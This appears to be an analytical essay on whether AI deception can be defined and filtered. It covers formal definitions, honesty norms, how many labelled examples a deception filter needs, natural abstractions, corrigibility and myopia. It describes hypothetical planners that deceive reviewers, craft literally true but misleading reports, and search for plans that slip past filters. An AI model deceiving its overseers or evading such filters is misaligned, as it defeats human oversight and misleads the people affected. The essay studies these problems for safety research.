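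Byrnes found part of this plausible and suggested a reason for it. If an AI dislikes the thought of deception, it will also somewhat dislike asking whether its plan is deceptive, much as people avoid asking whether they are wrong. Punishment could therefore make it worse at noticing its own deceptions. He suggested rewarding honest conduct instead. He also pointed out that penalising an AI for deception means penalising it for getting caught. dxu called the point about rewards interesting and did not rebut it. Neither cited experiments, which are needed to establish how real models respond to training against deception. But dxu's prediction is strongest for the method that Soares also had in mind, in which developers penalise whatever deception they can recognise and hope that this is enough.

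### Being able to deceive and doing it

The evidence that the ability to plan is inseparable from the ability to deceive seems good to me for any planner that has to deal with people. Hobson's search program could be excellent at arranging atoms without any model of people's beliefs, but a program that imitates a salesman needs one.

It is much less clear that a planner able to deceive must do so. The planner with four reports deceives the reviewer because it values only her approval. Thorstad can presumably plan the bank robbery that he would never commit. A commenter under Soares's essay described a business run by people like this, who treat certain rules as binding. One of them proposes turning their problem into a search through an abstract network and hiring contractors to carry out whatever the search returns, so that nobody in the firm does anything wrong. A colleague objects that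 this just gets round the rules, and that they should not do it unless they can check that the contractors would not have to break them. These people use the same intelligence to devise the trick from Soares's story and to recognise it.

Another commenter replied that this solution gives up on the block. They argued that the AI would have to guard the boundary constantly and with all its abilities, which makes honesty one of its goals, and that nobody knows how to direct an AI so thoroughly at any chosen goal. I think that fairly describes what remains in dispute. It is a much weaker claim than saying that planning leads to deception, because it concerns what developers can train. An honest and capable agent remains possible even if they cannot yet produce one on purpose.

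Soares's AI is trying to achieve an engineering result, while an ideal imitator is only trying to match its target. An imitator of the salesman gains nothing from a sale, so it would deceive for gain only if he would, or if training had given it goals of its own. TekhneMakre thought it would be very hard to keep training from doing that.

An imitator of someone who values honesty therefore has an example of planning combined with honesty. An imitator of the lying salesman does not, so developers would have to correct it with a penalty on lies. dxu expected this kind of arrangement to fail, where the main objective rewards one thing and punishments are added for the exceptions. Whether the penalty could produce more than a set of reflexes depends partly on whether the developers can specify what it should punish, including the report whose every sentence is true but which arrives five minutes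 before the deadline.

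## Whether deception can be defined without human values

Developers who penalise an imitator for deceiving people must first decide which of its outputs to penalise. dxu's fourth premise suggests that they cannot do this without describing human values. But that premise concerns all unwanted strategies, and deception may be easier to define than the others.

### Bad side effects

Yudkowsky explained the idea behind the premise in *Value-laden*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts. He calls a category value-laden if its borders depend on what people care about, so an agent could not reliably draw them without a lot of complicated information about human goals.

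Suppose someone asks an AI to cure cancer without any important side effects. If the cure raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably matters very little. If it raises her serotonin by 5% and her mood changes a lot, most people would consider that important. An AI could predict both changes perfectly and still not know which one to avoid, and it could not find out by studying more biology. Similarly, two people can agree about everything vodka does to the body and still disagree about whether it is a poison.

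Training examples may not settle what belongs in such a category either. Programmers might teach an AI what a person is from examples that don't include a brain frozen in the hope of reviving it later. By many simple measures a frozen brain is more like a rock than a living person, so the AI would probably classify it as a non-person. But the programmers would want the AI to be careful with it, for reasons that made no difference in any of their examples.

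The page describes an AI that learns facts about the world first and has no particular grasp of human concerns. Language models differ because they learn from human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current systems have to understand concepts such as honesty at a very early stage, but acknowledges that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

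Yudkowsky's page also suggests a way round the problem. "Any side effect" is broader than "bad side effect" but may be much simpler to describe, just as a library of every possible book takes less information to specify than a library with one particular book in it. Developers could therefore ask the AI to minimize all side effects and check the remaining ones with a person. A ban on all deception would also be broader than necessary, but it would be simpler than an exact filter only if someone can define deception without referring to what people want.

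### A weak army that defends

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, offer a definition of this kind. They start from a philosopher's definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They translate each part into a structural causal game, a diagram of what each agent knows, decides and gains, with probabilities attached. With such a diagram, one can change one part and work out how the agents would then have acted.

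An agent S deceives another agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision, meaning that S acts as it does in order to influence that decision and would have acted differently if the result had been assured anyway;
2. T believes the proposition and it is false, where believing it means acting as though one knew it to be true, and being disposed to act differently if one knew it to be false;
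3. S does not believe the proposition, in the same sense of "believe".

Their main example is a war game. S is an army with a 90% chance of being strong and a 10% chance of being weak. S knows which it is, but its opponent T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. S gets 2 points if T does not attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise.

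In one equilibrium of this game, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak army gets 2 points for defending, but only 1 for retreating and being attacked. T learns nothing from seeing S defend, so holding back is right nine times out of ten. Neither side can do better by changing its policy alone.

A weak army that defends meets all three conditions. It defends only to influence T, because if T were never going to attack, the army could retreat and get 3 points. T falsely believes that the army is strong, because it holds back, as it would if it knew the army was strong, and would attack if it knew the army was weak. The army's behaviour does not express a belief that it is strong, since it would defend whatever its strength.

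The conditions also exclude two kinds of innocent error. One submarine might honestly report a minefield's location to another, which misreads the message because of noise. This is not deception because the first submarine did not intend the false belief. A tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99% accurate might wrongly call a ball in. He intends the player to believe the call, but he is not deceiving the player because he believes it himself.

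The definition does not depend on whether the deception was good. People who disagree about whether the weak army should survive can agree that it deceived T. The definition does use facts about T's preferences, because these determine how T would act if it knew more. But an AI can learn these facts by observing T, much as it can learn what a drug does to serotonin, without sharing or approving of T's preferences.

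Two tests for intention can give different results for an imitator, which does not happen in the war game. Suppose the salesman tells a buyer that a damp wall is dry, and would not have said so if she had already decided to buy. A faithful copy of him would do the same in both situations, so a behavioural test would find the same intention. But if a developer draws the diagram with the imitator's own objective, which is to match the salesman's words, the buyer's decision does not affect the score, so influencing her cannot be the reason for the lie. On that reading, the salesman deceives her but his copy does not. A filter that has to catch copied lies should therefore use the behavioural test.

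Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions. Their test gives odd results even in the war game, where a strong army does not "believe" that it is strong, because it would have defended even if it were weak. They also note that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than measuring it by degree.

### Signals that everyone expects to mislead

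In the war game, T thinks there is a 90% chance that the army is strong, both before and after seeing it defend. If deceiving someone means moving their beliefs away from the truth, the weak army has not deceived T.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* explores this difficulty with fireflies. A firefly approaches a new area that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a firefly that sees a flash can be certain a mate is there. Then some predators evolve the same flash. The first fireflies to see it from a predator are certain they have found a mate and get eaten, which is deception by almost any standard.

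Over many generations, however, the surviving fireflies adjust. When they see a flash, they now expect a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the firefly's estimate of the chance of a predator rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so the signal has made its beliefs more accurate. The essay asks whether the flash has then stopped being deceptive. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept that it has. Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett instead define a signal's meaning by the cases in which sender and receiver have a common interest. By that definition, the flash still means "mate", and the predator's flash is still false.

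Whether expected lies count as deception matters for imitation because everybody expects some salesmen to lie. If such lies did not count, a filter could let through much of what it was built to remove.

A reader of the essay showed that expecting lies does not make them harmless. Suppose 49% of people are good, 49% are evil but truthful, and 2% are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. There is now a 96% chance that he is good and a 4% chance that he is an evil liar. If he is an evil liar, his answer has doubled the probability you give to the truth, from 2% to 4%, but it has also lowered your estimate that he is evil from 51% to 4%, as he wanted.

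The causal-game definition handles this well because it depends on what the receiver does. A firefly that flies towards the flash acts as though a mate were there, and would have stayed away if it had known about the predator, so it counts as deceived even though its probabilities are correct. If predators became so common that fireflies ignored the flash, the deception would end, but so would the benefit of flashing. The drawback is that "believes" now also covers someone who knowingly takes a good bet and loses.

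### Errors and reflexes

Researchers disagree about how much a definition of AI deception should depend on the deceiver's mind. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves out intention and counts signals as deceptive if they lead the receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the AI.

Thormann argues in a 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, that definitions based on behaviour alone fail to separate deception from error. Suppose a language model has picked up from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post when she asks for a source. Tarsney has proposed calling a statement deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs away from those she would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The model's answer is deceptive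 by this definition, even though the model was only passing on what it took to be true.

Thormann's alternative replaces beliefs and desires with simpler states that play similar roles. A generalised belief and a generalised desire together produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the system "desires" if what it "believes" is true. The two must also be able to vary separately. A thermostat has both, in its measured temperature and its target, while a table has neither. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false, itself represents it as false, and acts as it does because it wants her to believe it and expects this behaviour to achieve that. A thermostat cannot do this because it has no states about what anyone believes.

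This definition is also free of human values, but it does not always match the causal-game definition. A salesman who has never checked a wall might tell every buyer that it is dry. If the wall is damp, he deceives them under Ward and colleagues' definition, which requires only that he does not believe what he says. Thormann would count this as deception only if he thought the wall was damp. For a developer who wants to prevent fraud, the broader definition seems more useful here.

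Thormann's definition also leaves out reflexes. A model may flatter users because training penalised it for contradicting them, with no internal state about what they will believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, agree that whether deception is strategic or reflexive depends on the deceiver's beliefs, and they describe how hard it is to attribute beliefs to a language model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. The difficulty of identifying a model's beliefs is a serious obstacle for a filter, but it would remain even if everyone agreed about values.

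### Six cases

The table applies the causal-game definition to six situations. The user is the person who gave the AI its task.

| What the AI does | Does it deceive? | Would the user want it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Poker bluff:** raises with a weak hand, and the opponent folds | Yes | Yes |
| **Surprise party:** tells the guest of honour to expect a quiet dinner | Yes | Yes |
| **Reserve price:** does not tell a buyer that the seller would take $280,000, and the buyer wrongly assumes she needs $300,000 | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes, but the buyer would not |
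| **Doctor's simplification:** tells a patient that an antibiotic kills bacteria, when it only stops them multiplying | No, unless the detail would change what she does | Usually |
| **Selective report:** lists a supplier's punctual deliveries and omits its faulty parts, so that a manager renews the contract | Yes | No |
| **Flattery:** praises a weak business plan out of habit | No, unless the praise is intended to influence her decisions | Usually not |

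The reserve price example shows how broad the definition is. The negotiator keeps quiet to get a higher offer, and the buyer acts on a false assumption that the negotiator does not share. But the buyer already held that assumption, just as T already thought the army was probably strong. The three conditions do not distinguish between creating a false belief and leaving one uncorrected, and many people would call only the first deception. If the negotiator falsely said that the seller would refuse anything under $300,000, that would clearly be deception.

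The doctor's simplified explanation of the tablets may not count as deception, because a belief must affect what someone does. If the patient would finish the course either way, then in this sense she has no false belief about how the tablets work. But the explanation would be deceptive if it hid a risk that would have made her refuse the drug.

Deceptive behaviour is therefore not always unwanted, since the user asked for the deception in the bluff and the party. Unwanted behaviour is not always deceptive either. Habitual flattery is usually unwanted, but it involves no intention to influence anybody. Whether the negotiator's silence is unwanted depends on whether the seller's wishes or the buyer's count for more, which is a question about values.

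Even the user's own wishes may be hard to establish. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) notes that users list honesty among the properties they value most in an AI, but their feedback during conversations rewards the opposite. Someone might sincerely ask for frank advice about her business plan and then rate the flattering answer higher.

So dxu's premise is right about *unwanted* deception, but it does not hold for deception in general if either of these definitions is roughly correct. Developers could then forbid all deception instead of relying on human values to decide which deception is unwanted, provided they can accept what they lose.

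### The case for a blanket rule

A month before dxu's comment, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argued that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when AI of that period could have recognised this. The rule ignores why a system made a statement and how it affected the listener. A judge therefore needs to know about the world, but not about the system's beliefs or anyone's values, except perhaps to decide how much risk of falsehood is acceptable.

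They considered a rule that an AI must only say what it believes, and thought it would not be enough alone. Belief is hard to check, and a developer could deliberately build a system in which nobody could find any beliefs. The rule might also give a system an incentive to believe whatever it was useful to say. For example, the salesman's imitator could follow the rule by coming to believe that every wall is dry.

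Evans and colleagues then considered how their rule would affect useful falsehoods. A system can still tell stories if it makes clear that they are fiction. It can keep a secret by declining to comment, as long as it declines consistently enough that the refusal gives nothing away. The negotiator could decline every question about reserve prices, and a party planner could decline every question about anyone's weekend. The rule largely doesn't cover the poker bluff, because a bet is not a statement. It would forbid a kind lie about a bad haircut. For a few other uses, such as undercover police work, they suggest controlled exceptions that might require a court order.

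These drawbacks seem small compared with the harm from large-scale fraud, and a developer who needs a few exceptions can list them without describing everything people care about. Some capabilities would suffer more, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances that the AI system Cicero learned, but few people need an AI that is good at betraying allies.

The rule's larger weakness is that it permits selective reports in which every sentence is true. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites research in which language models used careful, literally accurate phrasing to change how readers interpreted legislation. The planner with four reports switched to the same method after a ban on false sentences.

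Evans and colleagues proposed handling such cases with follow-up questions. The manager could ask whether she would change her mind if she researched the supplier for a day, or whether a firm of independent auditors would say that the AI had misled her in the last three minutes. Either the AI answers truthfully and she finds out about the faulty parts, or it tells a plain falsehood, which the rule does cover. This is clever, but it works only if she is suspicious enough to ask and someone can tell that the answer is false.

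Developers have since adopted broader norms than this one. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats honesty as close to an absolute constraint. Claude should not tell even white lies that many people consider polite, such as claiming to love an unwelcome present. It may decline to share information, but it should never create a false impression through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The commentator thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, welcomed this and thought that such a norm has to allow no exceptions.

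However, Anthropic describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that someone has not consented to and would not consent to if she understood what was happening. This would probably permit the poker bluff, since the victim agreed to play, but applying it requires knowing what each person would agree to. The ban on selective emphasis also calls for judgement. If someone's pet has died of an illness that a vet could have treated, Claude may choose to emphasise that things look clearer in hindsight, but it should not say that nothing could have been done. This broader norm catches more deceptions than a rule against false statements, but it is harder to apply because it relies on some of the human judgement that a simple filter was supposed to avoid.

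OpenAI (2025), in its *Model Spec*, likewise tells its models to refuse to answer rather than lie when a user asks about confidential instructions. It permits a lie only as a last resort, for example when a refusal would reveal the secret. Two leading companies publish such strict norms for products they sell, which suggests that they consider a nearly complete ban on lying practical. This is weaker evidence that anyone can train a model to obey such a ban. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that frontier models now make fewer false statements by accident, but that researchers have documented incidents of strategic dishonesty.

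A blanket rule against deception would be especially hard to train into an imitator, because most people do not follow one. The imitator learns from records that contain white lies, sales talk and diplomatic evasions as well as fraud, so penalizing all deception would conflict with the training objective in many more situations than penalizing fraud alone.

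## How much information a filter needs

Developers who ban all deception don't have to decide which deceptions people want, but they still have to specify the ban. The fifth of dxu's premises concerns how much information that takes. The 2021 comment gave no way to measure this. In 2023, a reader of Soares's essay asked whether anyone had made a quantitative argument that it matters how natural a category is, and dxu replied with an argument based on counting categories.

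### Counting categories

Suppose that situations differ only in 20 yes/no features, such as whether the wall is damp and whether the customer can check. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible situations. A category is any set of these situations. Each situation is either in or out, so there are 2^(2^20) possible categories, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Specifying one exactly takes one bit per situation, or about a million bits.

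Each labelled example supplies one of these answers, so 100,000 different examples leave 948,576 situations unlabelled. Exactly half of the categories that fit the examples include any given unlabelled situation. A learner that started with no preference among categories has therefore learned nothing about the situations it has not seen. Each extra feature doubles the number of answers needed, and real conversations have far more than 20 features.

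dxu concluded that no ordinary amount of data can single out a category unless it belongs to a small privileged group that the learner is already inclined to find. These are the natural categories. dxu suspected that deception is not one of them, because nobody can define it precisely and so much depends on context.

The reader objected that this argument would rule out machine learning altogether. "Poetry" is one of the same huge number of possible categories, and nobody can define it well either, yet language models learned to write it. The reader added that people also learn not to deceive, and that their genes are too short to encode anything very unnatural. The human genome holds roughly six billion bits, while specifying an arbitrary category over 40 features would require about a trillion. So whatever people inherit that helps them learn about lying, it can't be a list of cases.

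dxu agreed that people are born with helpful biases, but noted that they still deceive each other. As for poetry, models picked it up while learning to predict text in general, and nobody had to put it into their objective. Developers who wanted honesty to arrive in the same way would need some larger objective that contained it, and dxu expected that to be just as hard to specify. This reply is weaker for an imitator than for Soares's engineering AI. An imitator of people has to predict them, and people lie, suspect each other of lying and argue about what counts. It has good reason to learn the concept, though its objective gives it no reason to stop lying.

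### What a prior is worth

A prior is a learner's preference for some categories over others before it sees any data. It can greatly reduce the number of examples the learner needs. Suppose the learner considers only rules that take 1,000 bits to write down, about 125 characters of plain text, and that one of these rules is correct. There are 2^1000 candidates, but a standard result in learning theory shows that a manageable number of examples is enough.

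Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a share ε of situations. The probability that a bad rule agrees with m random examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If there are |H| candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is less than |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With ε and δ both at 0.01, this is (693.1 + 4.6) / 0.01, or about 70,000. One person could label that many in seven months at a minute each.

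The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so a rule ten times as long needs only about ten times as many examples. A filter could therefore be quite complicated and still be learnable. For an arbitrary category over the 20 features, the formula gives about 73 million examples, which is about 70 times the number of possible situations. Developers would need fewer labels if they simply labeled every situation.

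The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of the situations in which the filter will later work. A planner can break this assumption just by changing its plans when the filter blocks the old ones. dxu thought more honesty training of the usual kind would not help, and compared it to teaching someone a foreign language by giving them ten times as many examples of a single sentence.

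### Mistakes about deception are worse than mistakes about poetry

dxu also argued that a learner can afford to get poetry slightly wrong. Two models may disagree about whether some unmetered prose is a poem, but so do people, and nothing terrible follows. They might agree just as well about typical lies and still differ over unusual ones, where a capable planner could do a lot of damage. dxu pictured poetry as a compact shape that a sphere covers fairly well, and deception as a shape with long spikes in every direction. A learner might capture most of its volume and miss the parts that matter.

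If only one plan in a hundred is deceptive, a filter that lets every plan through has an error rate of only 1%. Suppose the developers fix this by collecting many more deceptive examples, and the new filter misses only 1% of deceptive plans. If a planner then tries 1,000 independent deceptive plans, the chance that the filter catches them all is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so at least one will almost surely pass.

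To reduce the chance of a failure in 1,000 tries to 1%, the filter must miss no more than about one deceptive plan in 100,000. With that figure as ε, the formula gives about 70 million examples, which would take nearly 600 years to label instead of seven months. A planner that tries a million plans would need a filter a thousand times better. These numbers support dxu's claim far better than the count of categories does, because they apply even if deception has a short definition.

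They depend on the planner making many different attempts, however. It might make very few, or its attempts might all resemble each other, in which case the filter may catch every one. Suppose the filter is applied instead to the imitator that lies in 30% of the situations where the salesman is tempted, and its developers discard any answer the filter rejects and ask again. If the filter passes every honest answer and 1% of the lies, the share of lies among the answers that reach customers is 0.003 / 0.703, or about 0.4%. The filter is nearly useless against the planner, but it removes almost all of this imitator's lies because the imitator isn't searching for lies that pass. An imitator of HCH would probably do a lot of searching, though, and if any of that search came to favour plans that pass the filter, the first calculation would apply again.

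### Pointing to a concept the model already has

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Similarly, if a model had already learned a concept of deception, its developers would need only to indicate that this is the concept they mean.

Suppose the model has a million concepts and one of them is the right one. Choosing it takes about 20 bits.

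| What the developers must pick out | Bits | Examples for 1% error | Examples for 0.001% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a million concepts the model already has | 20 | 1,800 | 1.8 million |
| A rule written from scratch | 1,000 | 70,000 | 70 million |
| An arbitrary category over 20 features | 1,048,576 | 73 million | 73 billion |

Even the stricter standard now looks feasible, since fifteen people could label 1.8 million examples in about a year. But the entire reduction in labelling depends on one of the model's concepts matching what the developers mean by deception, including in the rare cases that a planner would exploit.

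In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth explained why a filter might need little information. He imagined a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. The model contains everything there is to know about trees, but nothing in it corresponds to the word "tree", so anyone using it to protect trees would first have to specify which molecules count. In many neural networks, by contrast, a single neuron or a simple combination of a few responds to trees, although nobody designed it to.

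Wentworth's explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a tree, such as the exact positions of its cells, make no predictable difference to anything far away, because noise drowns them out. The concept "tree" keeps the information that does make a difference. A system with limited capacity has to summarise the world to predict it, so many different systems should arrive at the same summaries. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He later clarified that he meant the things people care about, and was less sure about "human values" as a concept in its own right. Deception is a narrower concept than either, and predicting people requires that concept often enough that the hypothesis, if true, probably covers ordinary cases of deception.

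Wentworth and Lorell worked out when one mind's concept is certain to translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable that makes the observations independent once it is known. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if she could work hers out from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, at least approximately, because two distant parts of the gas are independent once you know the temperature, and you could work out the temperature from either part.

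The "only if" half has a short proof. Bob can use the first observation itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from that observation alone, and the same goes for the second. The theorem tolerates small errors, but variables of this kind do not always exist. Any one conversation with a clumsy salesman reveals that he is deceiving his customers, but if he is skilled, each conversation looks honest and only a comparison with the surveyor's report reveals the lie. In that case the theorem does not guarantee that the model has the concept of deception, though it might still have it for some other reason.

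Yudkowsky doubts that the hypothesis extends far enough. Replying to Wentworth's 2024 essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he wrote that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but expected larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals. An AI might have no concept like "easy to understand", because easiness is not a property of the environment. He counted human values and willingness to accept correction among these reflective concepts. Wentworth answered a year and a half later that an AI may well need such a concept to predict humans, but would not use it in its own thinking as a human does. An imitator would constantly need such concepts to predict its target. It could predict exactly when people would find an explanation misleading and still give that explanation when its target would.

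Choosing the right concept is also harder than the 20-bit figure suggests, because the labels come from people. Suppose that half of 1,800 examples are deceptive and the labellers overlook 2% of those. The concept "deceptive" then fails to match about 18 labels, while "a labeller would call this deceptive" matches them all. A learner that fits the labels as well as possible will choose the second concept, and more data of the same kind will only strengthen the evidence for it. *Alignment By Default* describes a range of data quality that is good enough to indicate the right concept but too poor to reveal how people collected the data, and concedes that this range may not exist. Wentworth gave only a 10–20% chance that training would pick out human values in this way, even if the model represented them simply, and the failure he most expected was a system that only appeared to work.

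Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree more about the limits of training than about abstractions. Yudkowsky guessed that they mostly disagreed about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at anything its builders intend, but Wentworth replied that he did not expect ordinary training to do that either.

### Behaviour does not fix a person's goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no quantity of records is enough to work out both what a target wants and how it plans. An imitator therefore can't separate the two from unlabeled records alone, as it would need to before a developer could keep the planning and change the goal.

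We can describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. If the person's behaviour is π, any pair with p(R) = π explains it perfectly. For every behaviour and every reward function, there is a planner that fits, because you can always choose one that produces π whatever the reward function is.

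Applied to the salesman, this allows some strange accounts of why he tells a buyer that a damp wall is dry:

- He wants sales and is good at getting them, apart from some ordinary human failings.
- He wants nothing at all, and would say the same things whatever he wanted.
- His only wish at every moment is to say exactly what he then says, and he fulfils it perfectly.
- He hates making sales, and is so bad at planning that he always does what brings them in.

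All four predict every word he will ever say, including his own explanations of his motives. Observing him longer cannot separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account does not single out the sensible one. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The sensible account can be used to compute the salesman's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into the second or third account, so neither can be much longer than the sensible one. The fourth account, in which the salesman hates sales, reverses the sign of the reward in the first and makes the planner reverse it back, so it is about as long as the first.

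They also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably longer than the silly ones. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and biases would have to include the sizes of many such effects. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that an explanation contains information that is not in the behaviour.

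The proof about simplicity assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. A model trained on text by millions of people explaining each other's motives may come close to having such a language, and "he said it to get the sale" may be a very short description in it. Somebody still has to decide to use that description. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions. They think people who agree about each other's motives must share some of these assumptions, and hope a few simple ones would be enough.

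Even with a good assumption about how a person plans, their behaviour may fit several goals. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the usual models of how people turn goals into behaviour. They found that more than one reward function typically fits the same behaviour, and worked out how far a person can depart from each model before it leads to wrong conclusions about their goals.

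None of this matters for plain imitation, because the imitator only has to reproduce π, but it does matter for a filter that depends on the salesman's real goals. dxu was right that such a filter needs information from outside the records, although the theorem does not show that it needs much. A filter for deception may not depend on his real goals, however. The behavioural test of intention depends only on what he would have said if the buyer had already decided, and all four accounts predict the same answer, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Choosing that test is also a normative assumption, but the developers make it only once and can write it in a paragraph.

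### Would a perfect filter solve alignment?

dxu's fifth premise also contains a claim of a kind that computer scientists call a reduction. You show that one problem is at least as hard as another by showing that a solution to the first would give you a solution to the second.

The reduction nearly works if the filter catches every unwanted plan. Developers could ask any capable planner for ways to cure a disease, discard the plans that the filter rejects and carry out one that passes. The result would be acceptable even if nobody had given the planner good goals. The filter only accepts or rejects plans, so it wouldn't choose the best of the acceptable ones, and the developers would still have to make sure that the planner does nothing except propose. But such a filter would provide most of what alignment researchers are looking for, so it is likely to be hard to build.

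A perfect filter for deception would give them much less, since the planner that buys up a town's water before a drought never has to lie. The reduction therefore fails for the filter that Hubinger's critics were discussing, and the fifth premise loses its main support in that case. A deception filter could still be as hard to build as a filter for everything, but dxu would need a separate argument to show that.

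Honesty could still replace much of the larger filter. If the planner has to answer truthfully when the townspeople ask what its plan would do to them, they can object, and they will probably stop the plan if they are able to. The townspeople then supply the information about what they value when it is needed, so the developers don't have to put it into the filter. This works only while people can understand the answers and have the power to act on them.

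The premise also wrongly equates how complex a filter is with how hard it is to learn. A program that recognises faces is long, yet machines learn it easily from examples. The combination of a safe may be only 20 bits long, but a thief who knows everything else about the safe still has to try about half a million combinations on average. A short description helps a learner only if the examples or the learner's inductive biases lead towards it.

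### Deference as a simpler target

Several researchers think the most useful short description is of accepting correction, rather than of honesty. They call an AI corrigible if it helps its operators correct it or shut it down even when its goals are wrong. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* dates the proposal to 2014 and attributes it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* raises the possibility that corrigibility has a relatively simple core and is not value-laden. The core would be something like humility. The AI would reason as though its understanding of what its operators want might be wrong in ways it cannot list, and would let them see and change what it does.

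Yudkowsky thinks this core is probably simpler than human values but would be very hard to instil by training on labelled examples. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons not to defer, so deference conflicts with the planning that the rest of its training rewards.

Paul Christiano is more hopeful. He has suggested that telling people honestly what is going on gets at the core of corrigibility, and that lying to them about tampering with a sensor is the central way to fail. On his view, filtering out deception towards operators may be much the same as filtering out resistance to correction.

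The most developed version comes from Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Yudkowsky. *0. CAST* describes corrigibility as the simple thing underneath obedience, caution, transparency, low impact and willingness to be shut down. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making it an AI's overriding goal, instead of trying to load human values. The AI would aim to empower a designated group of people to guide, correct and control it. Harms argues that any other overriding goal would give the AI a motive to resist.

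One reader found each of the listed properties attractive but could not see that they belonged to one concept. Another thought corrigibility is philosophically simple only for someone who already has the philosophy, and doubted that the philosophy itself is simple. No experiment has settled the matter, and in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms noted that there had been essentially no empirical work on his proposal, not even a benchmark.

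If he is right, developers could make an AI honest with its operators without specifying honesty separately, because people can't easily correct an AI that has misled them. The salesman's customers would benefit less, because his imitator would be corrigible to the firm that runs it. If the firm wanted to sell damp houses, a perfectly corrigible imitator might keep lying to buyers and report every lie to its manager.

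### Forbidding too much

In the calculation with 1,000 plans, the filter's two kinds of error have very different consequences. A single deceptive plan that passes may cause a disaster, while rejecting an honest plan only means that the planner has to find another. If a filter rejects 90% of honest plans, the planner will need about ten tries on average to get one through, which is little extra work for a fast machine. Developers can therefore look for an overapproximation, a filter that rejects all deceptive plans and some honest ones, instead of an exact filter.

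Suppose, for example, that the planner with four reports can communicate with the reviewer only through a standard form. A separate program fills in the form with the result of every test, and the reviewer chooses when to read it. The planner can no longer send the false report, the misleading one or the one that arrives just before her deadline. This rule doesn't define deception and contains almost nothing about what people value. But it also stops the planner from explaining an unusual design in its own words, so some good projects will fail.

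dxu foresaw this reply. Deception has such an odd shape, dxu wrote, that nobody can neatly define even a larger region guaranteed to enclose it. The standard form does not refute this, because the planner might still arrange for the tests to miss the fault. Each further restriction would close another gap and remove more of what the planner is useful for. For an imitator of the salesman, talking people into buying is the job, and a rule broad enough to enclose every way of misleading them would leave it with little to say.

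## Short-sighted objectives as a filter

Hubinger chose myopia as his filter because deception usually means giving something up now for a later gain. If the grid robot in *Risks from Learned Optimization* pursued its own goal only within the current run, it would head straight for that goal the first time instead of pretending, and training would correct it. This filter wouldn't require anyone to define deception or list its forms.

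A short-sighted objective would not stop a model from copying a lie, or from telling one that achieves its goal immediately, such as a lie that closes a sale the same afternoon. Hubinger hoped only that a model imitating an honest target would have no reason of its own to deceive the people training it.

### Five things that can be short-sighted

The commenters under evhub's post used "myopic" for several different properties, and TekhneMakre separated five of them.

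| What is myopic | What this means | Would it be true of an imitator of HCH? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training never rewards the model for giving up reward now to get more in a later episode | Yes |
| Objective | Scoring an answer takes no understanding of distant consequences | No, because HCH's answers depend on such understanding |
| Behaviour | The model's outputs do not reliably bring about chosen distant results | No, if it is to be useful |
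| Thought | The model does not reason about distant consequences | No |
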